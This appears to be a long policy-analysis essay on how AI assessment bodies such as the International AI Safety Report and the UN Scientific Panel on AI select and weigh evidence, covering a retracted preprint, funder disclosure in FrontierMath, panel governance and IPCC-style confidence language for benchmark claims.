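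An outsider who knew about materials science raised the alarm, according to *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor took their concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May, MIT published *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), which includes a letter stating that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn because the student, who had left the university, had not done so himself. It did not publish its detailed findings, citing student privacy laws.

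Two official bodies used the study while the review was under way, though neither could have known about the review. On 27 March, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service summarised it for members of Congress as one of three examples in *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), without mentioning that it was a preprint. Five days later, the president of the European Central Bank cited it in a footnote to her speech *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025). Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that the paper also came up in Congress. It is not among the first 154 references of the 2026 Report, which include several other studies of AI and productivity.

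The materials study changed the analyst's conclusion. The other two examples, about programmers and customer service agents, both suggested that AI helps less experienced workers most. The materials study suggested the opposite, so she told Congress that the effect probably depended on the tool. She was explaining a disagreement that an unreliable source had created. The Congressional Research Service removed the study in May, and the updated version reports only that less experienced workers gained more.

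The service quickly corrected its document and added a note saying so. Lagarde had cited the study along with two others, on running a business and on investing, to argue that AI helps high performers most in complex work. The other two may be enough to support her argument, but in July 2026 the speech on the bank's website still had the footnote and no correction.

Waiting for peer review would have kept the study out of both documents, since no journal had published it by May. But that would have been partly luck. Referees rarely see raw data or call the company where a study took place, and the journal might well have published the paper if nobody had complained. A specialist from another field provided the useful check by reading the paper closely and asking whether such an experiment could have happened.

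### What only the developer knows

The materials study and a developer's report on its own model have something in common, because in both cases readers have to trust somebody else's account of private data. How much an outsider can do about this depends on what the developer is reporting:

| What a company reports | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| A score on a public benchmark | Run the test on the released model, though perhaps without the company's own tools and computing budget |
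| What the model did before the company added safeguards | Only with access from the company |
| That test questions were not in the training data | Compare scores on older and newer questions, which gives indirect evidence |
| That criminals used the model | Compare with accounts from victims and security firms |
| The number of users | Compare with surveys |

Bengio and colleagues rely on such reports even in their opening list of key developments, where they write that "security analyses by AI companies indicate" that attackers are using AI tools. This wording is good because it shows an official where the claim comes from, even though the list has no references. The same list gives no source for its figure of at least 700 million people using leading AI systems each week. The figure probably comes from OpenAI, which had reported 700 million weekly ChatGPT users.

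When a company admits something that seems to hurt it, an assessor should give the admission somewhat more weight than a boast, but still look for an outside test. Companies that wanted only to sell their products might have kept quiet about their inconclusive biological weapons tests in 2025. But a warning that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is, and may support the company's case for particular regulations.

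Tran and colleagues found that universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in regulatory comments of the same length. When businesses cited research by their own staff, 64% of those citations (75 of 117) were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. The researchers present this comparison as exploratory, and the sample of 117 business citations is small.

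### Who pays, and who gets cited

Research that companies pay for is also cited more. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified funders from the acknowledgements. Industry funded about 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of those with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with only other funding and 2% of those with none.

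Companies can afford larger experiments and hire well-known researchers, and other scientists may cite the results because they are useful, so these numbers don't show that companies buy citations. But the 2025 Report lists influence on other scientists among its signs of a good source, and an assessor who looks for influential papers will tend to find industry-funded ones.

Gnewuch and Ruas also describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, meaning that its authors mostly cite other industry-funded work. The difference they report is only about 2%, which seems too small to worry an assessor much. Their data lacked NeurIPS, ended in 2022, and missed any funding that authors didn't acknowledge.

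According to *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023), papers written jointly by companies and universities are cited three times as often as purely academic papers and over 50% more often than purely corporate ones, although a few famous papers distort the averages. Such a joint paper gets no asterisk in the 2026 Report if half or fewer of its authors work for the company.

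Marking a paper with its authors' affiliations can miss a company's interest entirely, as the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows. Epoch AI, a non-profit organisation, published the paper in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, while earlier models had scored no more than 2%. That day Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the paper. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions, although it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

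Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, accepted that the organisation should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. An assessor who read the paper on 5 December, the cut-off date for the 2025 Report, therefore could not have found out who had paid for it.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but this was a different version of the model, probably with less computing power per problem, and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems. Even without training on a test, a developer can benefit from seeing it, for instance by using the problems to choose between versions of a model. Epoch AI had withheld the solutions to some problems to look for such effects. The funding is a reason to prefer scores on those problems,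 or scores that Epoch AI measured itself, but it is a poor reason to discard the benchmark.

### What a rule against preprints would leave out

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's (2025) review of AI safety research, *AI Safety for Everyone*, mainly covers peer-reviewed work. They searched two large indexes of published research, added papers by following references from 11 influential ones, and ended up with 383. They acknowledge that this method missed some work, because AI safety research often appears first on preprint servers, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish much of their work themselves, and some communities discuss the subject mainly on forums such as LessWrong. The search also closed on 1 November 2023, more than a year before the paper came out.

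Whether these omissions matter depends on the conclusion. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety includes a lot of ordinary engineering as well as concern about human extinction. The 383 papers are enough to establish this, because the engineering papers would still count if preprints were added.

Conclusions about each topic's share of the papers are much less secure. The largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an AI system would let people correct it. Researchers who study that question are among those most likely to publish on forums and preprint servers, so the group's small share may partly reflect where Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for papers. Kasirzadeh later helped write the 2026 Report, which accepts all these kinds of source except most forum posts.

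If preprints and company documents had been banned, only 40 of the 2026 Report's first 154 references would clearly have qualified. The report would have lost most of its evidence about current models, including METR's time horizons in the version it cites. Officials would probably have learned about those models from company announcements and the press instead.

The opposing worry is that officials and journalists can't tell a preprint from a reviewed paper. Suh and colleagues note that politicians and the media cited unreviewed preprints during the pandemic and sometimes spread claims that turned out to be unverified. The MIT case is another example.

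A better rule would consider how quickly a claim goes out of date and how easily others can check it. A benchmark score for a public model goes out of date within months, and a competent laboratory can often reproduce it in days, so assessors should accept it from a preprint. A claim about how AI changes scientists' work goes out of date more slowly, and nobody can reproduce it from a preprint with secret data. Congress, for example, would have lost very little by waiting a year for the materials study. The hardest cases are claims that go out of date quickly and only the developer can check, such as what a model did before the company added safeguards. Assessors should include these claims if they matter, and should name the company in the sentence.

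### Labels, reruns and a last check

Assessors could also adopt cheaper precautions than a ban. The two cases from 2024 give some idea of how well each would work:

| Precaution | The MIT study | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| Label every preprint | Readers would have known that no journal had published it | Readers would have learned nothing about the funding |
| Name the funder | No help | Possible only from 20 December 2024 |
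| Ask the authors for data or a contact at the company | Might have exposed the problem | Might have prompted disclosure, but the contract forbade it |
| Have somebody else repeat the work | Impossible without the data | Epoch AI's own test gave 10% instead of 25%, under different conditions |
| Check every source again just before publication | Useful only from 16 May 2025 | Would have turned up the new acknowledgement |

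Labels are the easiest of these to add, and Suh and colleagues recommend them, as the InterAcademy Council did for the IPCC. But when half of the references are preprints, readers will soon stop noticing the label. It would be more useful in the text, next to findings that depend on a single unreviewed study. If the Congressional Research Service had written "in a study that no journal has yet published", a careful reader would have treated the third example differently from the other two.

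Repeating the work is the strongest check and the most expensive, so assessors would have to save it for the few results that support their main findings. The UK AI Security Institute is well placed to help, since its staff already work in the International AI Safety Report's secretariat. A few months before publication, the assessors could send the institute the ten or twenty scores that matter most. The institute couldn't repeat a field experiment in a company, so the assessors should look for a second study with different data before they state a general finding from such an experiment.

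Rechecking the sources at the end takes little skill. Somebody opens each preprint's page and looks for a withdrawal notice, a new version or a published article. At five minutes each, a thousand preprints would take one person about two working weeks, and software could do much of it faster. The International AI Safety Report has about two months between its cut-off date and publication, which is enough time. The check would catch duplicates like the licensing audit and changes like the FrontierMath acknowledgement. It would not have stopped a report published in April 2025 from citing the materials study, so somebody also has to keep checking after publication and correct the online version, as the Congressional Research Service did.

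## Who decides what counts as science, and on what authority?

Before assessors judge the quality of any benchmark, somebody has to choose the assessors and decide which subjects they will cover. For the 2026 Report, governments left most of these decisions to the Chair and the writers. The UN Panel's 40 members control their own text, but governments chose the members and barred them from dealing with military AI. At the IPCC, scientists write the reports and governments approve the summaries.

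### Boundary-work

In a 1983 article in the *American Sociological Review*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term boundary-work for the effort to mark some claims, people or methods as scientific and others as not. Philosophers had long looked for a rule that separates science from everything else, but Gieryn asked how scientists draw the line in practice and what they gain from it. He found that scientists draw it to expand their authority into areas that other professions claim, to expel rivals who also call themselves scientists, and to protect their autonomy from outsiders such as politicians.

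His example of expulsion is phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. George Combe, a lawyer, taught that the shape of a person's skull revealed their character. The city's anatomists replied that this was not science, because phrenologists kept their theories too vague to refute and relied on popular support. Combe answered that he was the one who followed observation. The anatomists won, and Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic in 1836. Phrenology never got its own section at the British Association for the Advancement of Science. This benefited the anatomists, who were competing with phrenologists for authority over the study of the brain.

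Gieryn also noticed that scientists describe science differently depending on the rival. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed science's practical usefulness when arguing with the clergy, and its pure theory when comparing it with engineering.

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff studied scientists who advise American regulators. Regulators often have to act on incomplete evidence, so their advisers must judge how much proof is enough, which is partly a political question. Whether a question is called "science" or "policy" determines whether experts or officials decide it. Jasanoff concluded that advice worked better when the two groups negotiated the boundary between science and policy than when they pretended it was already fixed.

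Around 2000, David Guston developed the related idea of a boundary organisation, which works between science and politics, involves people from both and answers to both. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a common example. It gets its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers, so neither side can easily dismiss its results as the other's propaganda.

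Guston also co-wrote *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003), which sets out three qualities that make scientific advice effective. *Credibility* is the scientific adequacy of the evidence and arguments. *Salience* is their relevance to the decision. *Legitimacy* is the perception that the process was fair and respected the different parties' values. Efforts to increase one can reduce another. For example, a panel that adds government officials to seem more legitimate may look less credible to scientists.

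### What the 2026 Report left out

The 2025 Report covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the 2026 Report that they have dropped all four. They now concentrate on "emerging risks", which they define as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio explains in his foreword that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the work of others, including the UN Panel.

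The word "emerging" is a little misleading, because the new scope still includes AI-generated scams and intimate images, which the writers call well documented, as well as effects on jobs and human autonomy. So the scope doesn't separate future harms from present ones, or technical problems from social ones. It is hard to see a principle that would keep job losses and drop copyright, so the decision makes more sense as a practical division of labour.

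A report's scope affects which evidence it includes more than any rule about sources. The 2026 Report may cite a rough preprint on a new hacking test but leave out the best study of bias in hiring, because no chapter covers that subject.

Bengio and colleagues include no section on bias, but this is not quite expulsion in Gieryn's sense, because they don't call such research unscientific. They point readers to other bodies that cover it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses a simple definition under which research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Research on bias and privacy plainly qualifies. The paper argues that many safety researchers would probably accept this definition, but that in practice they and the organisations that govern AI safety use a narrower one. Because Bengio and colleagues' report has "AI Safety" in its title, an official who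 finds no section on bias could easily conclude that bias is not a safety problem, especially if they miss the footnote.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers seem to have similar doubts about tests. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares papers on AI ethics, where much of the work on bias appears, with papers on AI safety. About 75% of the ethics papers and 76% of the safety papers include the theme that safety claims need evidence to have authority. This theme is most common among papers in which the two fields coexist without engaging with each other. Assessors who leave out bias may therefore also miss useful criticism of benchmarks in general.

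The division of labour works only if the other body does its share. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, the Umeå University researchers who questioned the UN Panel's independence, complain that the Panel emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and gives "much thinner treatment" to the harms and inequalities of existing systems. The Panel's table of contents doesn't really support this. In its findings by domain, human rights, democracy, culture and child safety take up about five pages, while security and the environment share about three. Several of its general findings are also about inequality between countries and languages.

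Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case when they object that the Panel doesn't explain how it selected and ranked its topics. The 2026 Report dropped four subjects, including the environment, which the Panel lists among the areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions. Officials who want an assessment of AI's energy and water use will therefore find little in either document.

### Full discretion or government approval

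Bengio and colleagues state that the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content, and that the government nominees on the advisory panel gave only technical feedback. They also make no policy recommendations. In Gieryn's terms, they are protecting their autonomy. Together, the two positions work as a bargain: scientists stay out of policy, and in return governments leave the findings to them.

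The main advantage is that no government can delete an inconvenient sentence, but the main disadvantage is that governments don't have to stand by what the report says. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the supporting governments, any individual writer or even the Chair, so a minister who dislikes a finding can ignore it without contradicting anything their government has signed.

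IPCC reports bind governments more tightly. Jessica O'Reilly describes how this works in a chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's *Processes* (2022). At the 2021 session to approve Working Group I's summary, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence about human influence on the climate. The scientists' co-chair, Valérie Masson-Delmotte, replied that it was a statement of fact. The delegates agreed to say that humans had unequivocally warmed the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the "climate system", and Saudi Arabia accepted the sentence after another small edit.

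The scientists gave up very little in this compromise, and it put a major oil exporter on record as agreeing that humans have warmed the planet. Nobody has obtained a comparable commitment about AI from the United States or China.

But O'Reilly also shows how governments can misuse the process. Saudi Arabia repeatedly asked for numbers or defined terms, which slowed the meeting and cast doubt on statements that were hard to quantify. German delegates objected that facts needed no such terms. O'Reilly suggests that IPCC authors now use more of this language partly because they expect governments to ask for it. If she is right, governments influence the text well before they meet to approve it.

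Such demands can also exclude evidence. O'Reilly argues that knowledge that doesn't fit the IPCC's scales, such as small anthropological studies and Indigenous knowledge, rarely becomes a "key finding". AI assessors could make a similar mistake by preferring benchmark scores to, say, interviews with nurses about how they use a chatbot, just because the scores are given as percentages.

Speed is a fairly weak argument against government approval, because the rest of the IPCC's process takes far longer. The 2021 approval session lasted 12 days. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 7% in that time ($2^{12/122} \approx 1.07$).

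A better argument against having governments approve every line is that those with the most at stake could block the most useful sentences. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, and either government could hold up a statement that its companies' models were easier to misuse. Governments could avoid part of this problem by approving only a short list of general findings and leaving results about named models to the scientists.

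The UN Panel does not have full freedom over its scope, but its text does not need government approval. The UN's *FAQ* states that the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". Before the Panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting a separate advisory council review the annual report, with the stated aim of balancing scientific independence with political legitimacy. The final design has no such council.

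However, governments had already limited the Panel to non-military AI through the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel's members therefore treat the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside their mandate wherever it concerns the military. The same score on a virology test could be relevant to both a terrorist group and an army, but the members can discuss only its relevance to the terrorist group. The scientists can't change this limit, unlike the scope of the 2026 Report.

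Governments also control whether the Panel continues. The General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference in 2027, during a review of the Global Digital Compact. This makes the Panel accountable to governments, as in the double accountability to politics and science that Guston described. Its accountability to scientists is weaker, because the members published their first report without describing any outside review.

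Jasanoff's main point also applies to the Panel, whose mandate is to be "non-prescriptive". In the United Nations report, its members write that regular dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists is critical, and that existing meetings are too limited. They call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting this dialogue, complementary to other venues. This is mild, but it is still advice about which institution should get a role. It favours the organisation that houses the Panel, and no test result could establish it. A list of possible hosts, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, would have fitted the mandate better.

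### How the UN Panel got its members

Under a draft UN resolution of May 2025, a special committee would have chosen the members of the Scientific Panel on AI. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, governments would have nominated and elected ten of the committee's members, and the UN Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten. In the final version, the Secretary-General recommends all 40 Panel members and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

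Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that his bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominations and to give the Panel some guidance on administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both positions are understandable, since governments with few AI researchers had reason to fear that "independent experts" would mostly mean experts from rich countries, and a panel of government delegates would have had trouble convincing scientists.

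More than 2,600 people applied for the Panel's 40 seats. The resolution that set up the Panel had passed without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States insisted on a vote over the appointments. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reports that the United States also objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members. Two of the 40 members are nevertheless American, the maximum for any country.

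The complaint about overreach concerns the UN's role rather than the science, since someone could think the UN shouldn't assess AI and still accept every finding in the Panel's report. The complaint about transparency is more relevant. The UN has published its general criteria and named the three UN bodies that reviewed the applications, but the criteria are broad enough to justify many different lists of 40 people.

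The British representative voted for the appointments and urged the UN Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. The founding resolution contains almost no such procedures. According to Oweke, governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The Panel's members have to write their own rules and apply them to themselves, whereas in the IPCC all the member governments decide the rules of procedure.

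The members' first report contains no rule for settling disagreements. Tucker and colleagues want the members to set out competing views instead of playing down their differences. Governments would learn more from a short minority statement on a disputed finding than from the phrase "broad consensus".

### Employers, donors and disclosure

Four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* identifies two of them, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Company researchers know things about AI systems that outsiders don't, so there is a good case for including some. But they may have to help judge their employers' test results, and the Panel's report mentions no rule excluding them from those discussions.

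Ukraine's representative raised another possible conflict of interest, telling the General Assembly that the expert Russia had nominated held a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The allegation came from a government at war with Russia, but a published declaration of interests would have let others check it.

Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution doesn't require the UN to publish them. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, according to Tucker and colleagues. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

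Members of the Panel promise not to take instructions from governments or anybody else. This helps against direct pressure but does little about conflicts of interest, because an expert can favour an employer or funder without being told to.

The Panel's report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. It omits how much each gave and on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues raised this in July but added that missing details are not evidence of capture. One of them, Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both connections at the end, which is more than the Panel's report discloses about its individual members.

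The most serious allegation came in September, when Ahmed reported in an investigation for Byline Times that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the Panel assesses. According to the article's headline, the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Tucker and colleagues did not report such ties when they examined the Panel's independence two months earlier, so the allegation needs confirmation from a second, independent source.

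Even a confirmed tie to a donor would not show that the donor had changed a finding. The Panel's members warn about the concentration of AI in a few companies and about developers who test their own models, and neither warning obviously helps OpenAI or Anthropic. But a donor could also influence what the Panel leaves out, which is much harder to see. The UN could settle part of the matter by publishing the amounts and conditions of the donations and each member's declaration.

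The same applies to the Panel's staff. According to Oweke, governments preferred a secretariat drawn from many UN bodies to one run by the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, which also includes staff from two other UN agencies. Tucker and colleagues object that the office has its own policy mandate. As a partial safeguard, the staff who help with drafting report to the Panel's members on matters of content.

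### A dispute over a definition

People can also influence which evidence seems relevant by choosing a definition. In Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares four official definitions of AI:

| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | How it describes autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Humans define them | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
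| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit", no mention of humans | Systems vary in it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit", no mention of humans | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
| UN Panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | Systems have "varying degrees" of it |

The Panel describes AI systems as machines that, "broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that this wording hides the people who build the systems, and that governments will copy the omission into their policies. He also blames Bengio's concern with extinction risks, which he thinks treats AI as an actor and so helps the industry.

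His comparison is accurate, and the trend he describes is real. The difference also affects which evidence counts. Tests of what AI can do are the natural evidence if AI is something that acts, but if it is a product that companies design, assessors also need evidence about the companies' decisions, such as which warnings they ignored before a release.

The argument about motives is weaker. The OECD had removed the words "human-defined" by 2023, well before the Panel existed. The phrase "learn from experience", which Salvaggio considers ideological, has been ordinary technical language in machine learning for decades. He acknowledges that the Panel's members also write that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. Forty people agreed on the definition, and he gives no evidence that Bengio's views determined it. The Panel could answer the reasonable part of the objection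 by adding that people design these systems and choose what to train them for.

### When the gatekeeper has an interest

Boundary-work explains why someone might want to exclude evidence, but it can't show whether the evidence was any good. The Edinburgh anatomists had an interest in defeating the phrenologists and were also right that skull shape doesn't reveal character.

A simple calculation shows how much a reader should conclude from a gatekeeper's interest. Suppose that half of the studies submitted to a panel are sound. A disinterested panel rejects 90% of the unsound studies and 10% of the sound ones, so a rejected study has a 10% chance of being sound. Now suppose that the panel has an interest in the outcome and rejects 60% of the sound studies, along with the same 90% of the unsound ones. The chance that a rejected study is sound becomes

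$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 40\%.$$

Learning about the panel's interest should therefore make the reader take rejected studies much more seriously. But the chance that a rejected study is sound is still below the 50% the reader would have assumed before the panel decided. It would rise above 50% only if the panel rejected sound studies more often than unsound ones, as a cigarette company might when deciding which research on smoking to publish.

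An exclusion can also do harm when nobody obviously stands to gain from it. The IPCC's 2007 report did not assess how rapid ice flow might add to sea-level rise, though it noted the omission. As O'Reilly points out, a levee built for the middle of the projected range is very different from one built for the upper end. A critic who looked only for hidden interests would probably have missed this omission.

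If an assessment panel leaves out a public benchmark, someone else can run it and see whether the result would have changed a finding. This is often a more direct check than asking who benefits from the omission. It is much harder to do for private tests and studies of people, so who benefits matters more in those cases.

Some of the most important limits on what counts as benchmark evidence form before any panel meets. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) observes that anyone can publish a benchmark, but few become shared standards. A benchmark succeeds only if researchers notice it and it fits their existing interests. Once it does, other researchers are under pressure to compete on it. The paper borrows a comparison with sport from the scholars Orr and Kang, in which certain institutions make the rules and decide what counts as a win.

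That study and the two on the boundaries of AI safety deal with research communities. Somebody would have to follow the arguments over particular sentences, as O'Reilly did for the IPCC, to see how an assessment panel draws its own boundaries. The drafts and reviewers' comments for the 2026 Report would be a good place to start, if the secretariat released them.

Epoch AI is, in practice, one of these rule-making institutions. It supplied the scores for the main progress charts in both international reports and created one of the tests on them. No government appointed it, and no resolution requires its staff to disclose their interests to the UN. It may well have earned its position through careful work, but the governments that argued for months about who should sit on the UN Panel had no say in who would supply the Panel's numbers.

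## Would IPCC confidence language work for benchmark findings?

IPCC confidence language would work for some findings about AI if it were changed first. Most readers misunderstand its probability terms, even with the numbers beside them, and IPCC authors disagree about how its scales relate to each other. A finding about AI would also need a date, because it can become false within months.

### What readers make of "very likely"

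Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability its authors meant. For each sentence, volunteers gave a best estimate and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with it. Some saw only the sentences, while others could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time.

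"Very likely" means a probability above 90%. Only 3% of the volunteers without the table and 6% of those with it gave a range entirely above 90%. This is a strict test, since an answer of "85% to 99%" would count as only partly right. But the volunteers' best estimates were also too close to 50%, especially for the more extreme terms.

About half of the volunteers gave "very unlikely" a range entirely above the IPCC's limit of 10%, and the table didn't help. Awkward sentences may explain part of this. The researchers had altered four sentences to get enough examples, and one of the altered sentences described heatwaves as very unlikely not to become more frequent. AI assessors should avoid such double negatives. Negative terms aren't worse in every respect, though. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which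 people disagreed less about "unlikely" than about "likely".

A much larger experiment produced the same drift towards 50%. It drew almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages, according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people read the terms as the IPCC meant them, rising to 40% when they also saw the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Printing the range is easy and clearly helps, but most people still misread the terms.

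Translation makes the problem worse. *Lost in translation?* reports that the Chinese public's interpretations were further from the IPCC's definitions than the British public's, and varied more. The UN Panel publishes its summary in six languages, so it would face the same problem. Numbers would help here too, since Budescu found that they made the terms' meanings more similar across languages.

IPCC authors disagreed about whether to change anything. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote Shreekant Gupta, who thought the IPCC would do well to consider the large experiment carefully. Another author, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need, because policymakers at a report's launch had understood the terms and raised no serious objection. Officials may well understand the terms better than the public does, but their lack of serious objections is poor evidence of that, because people rarely object to a word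 they wrongly think they understand.

The IPCC could also change the definitions to match ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, point out that official vocabularies for uncertainty vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few. Budescu reports that about 40% of Australian and British answers matched ranges derived from how Americans understand the words, while 26% matched the IPCC's ranges. New definitions would confuse anyone comparing new IPCC reports with old ones. The international AI reports have no past findings in calibrated language, so they could use tested definitions from the start.

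Some AI safety researchers have a simpler proposal, which is to borrow the IPCC's terms and put the probability range in brackets after each one. The experiments support including the ranges, but the terms are too coarse for extreme risks. A 1% chance of catastrophe and a 0.01% chance would both be "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is a hundred times as high. For such risks, assessors should give a number or say that they can't estimate one.

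### What authors make of the scales

Kause and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors about the official guidance. Of the 16 physical scientists who answered, 13 (81%) said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers. When the researchers described different combinations of evidence and agreement, respondents' confidence rose more with evidence than with agreement. Respondents also gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it came with medium rather than high confidence, although the IPCC defines only one range for each term.

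In interviews, 14 people who had worked on two IPCC special reports or trained their authors gave conflicting accounts of the scales. Most treated the grid of evidence and agreement as a conversion table, although the guidance gives no formula. Two thought a confidence level also meant that the author was personally vouching for the finding. Some teams added the scales' terms only after writing the text, which makes it less likely that the terms guided their judgement.

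Summaries also tend to leave out weakly supported findings. Low-certainty terms were fairly common in the chapters of recent special reports but nearly absent from the summaries. One author explained that governments could reasonably ask why they were being told about something scientists had low confidence in. Leaving out such findings would do more damage in an AI assessment, because some of the gravest risks have the weakest evidence.

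Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) argue in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* that the IPCC already sounds too cautious. They counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in Working Group I's part of the Fifth Assessment Report. In its Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were "medium" or lower. The strongest terms never exceeded 8% in the summaries or the main text of the chapters. The researchers contrast this caution with the overwhelming scientific consensus that people are changing the climate.

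But authors may state a finding as plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming, and a count of qualifiers misses those sentences. The report is therefore probably less tentative than the count makes it look. An AI assessment could easily give the same impression if it labeled every uncertain detail "medium confidence" and left the facts that everyone accepts unlabeled.

Assessors face a harder problem when a study gives a probability but they don't fully trust the study. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) gives the example of greenhouse gases, which the IPCC said had "likely" caused 0.5 to 1.3°C of warming between 1951 and 2010. The two underlying studies implied "very likely", but the IPCC lowered the term to allow for remaining uncertainties. Elsewhere in the same report, it attached a confidence level to the probability instead.

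Dethier suggests a way to choose between likelihood and confidence. If authors are fairly sure that correcting a flaw would weaken the support for a finding, they should lower the likelihood. If they don't know which way the correction would go, they should express the doubt as a confidence level. This works well for benchmarks. Leaked questions usually raise a score, so an assessor who suspects a leak should lower the estimate of the model's ability. An unchecked scoring script could err in either direction, so the assessor should lower their confidence instead.

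### Three claims about AI, rated

The following ratings are only the author's illustration. No panel has issued them, and another team could defend different levels.

A benchmark score, such as CAISI's 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, the test of browser attacks, is a record of what happened and needs no confidence level. An author needs one only to claim that other competent testers would get about the same result. The later joint assessment got 24% on the same test. Two measurements, both involving CAISI, are medium evidence for that claim. Agreement is high because the scores are less than 3 points apart, but the range given for the score should be wider than CAISI's published margin.

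> GLM-5.2 scores about 20–25% on ExploitBench under test conditions like those of the American and British testing bodies (medium evidence, high agreement; high confidence; tests up to July 2026). The traceable account lists two official measurements, 21.4% and 24%. The testers did not explain the difference, so the range allows for changes in settings. The rating does not cover attacks on browsers in real use.

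A claim that GLM-5.2 could break into a fifth of real browsers would need a separate rating, and the same two scores would be limited evidence for it.

METR's measurements of time horizons cover models going back to 2019, and AISI's hacking tasks give a second line of evidence for rapid growth. The evidence for growth is therefore robust, and agreement is high. The rate is less certain because the estimated doubling time has nearly halved and METR has changed its tasks. The IPCC's guidance allows for cases like this, where authors know the direction of a change better than its size.

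> The length of well-specified software tasks that leading AI agents complete half the time grew rapidly from 2019 to November 2026 (robust evidence, high agreement; high confidence). It doubled about every three and a half to seven months, with faster growth in recent years (medium evidence, medium agreement; medium confidence). Traceable account: The doubling rate is estimated mainly from one organisation's tasks. Reanalysing how long the tasks take humans changed the original doubling time by less than 10%. The finding does not cover open-ended projects.

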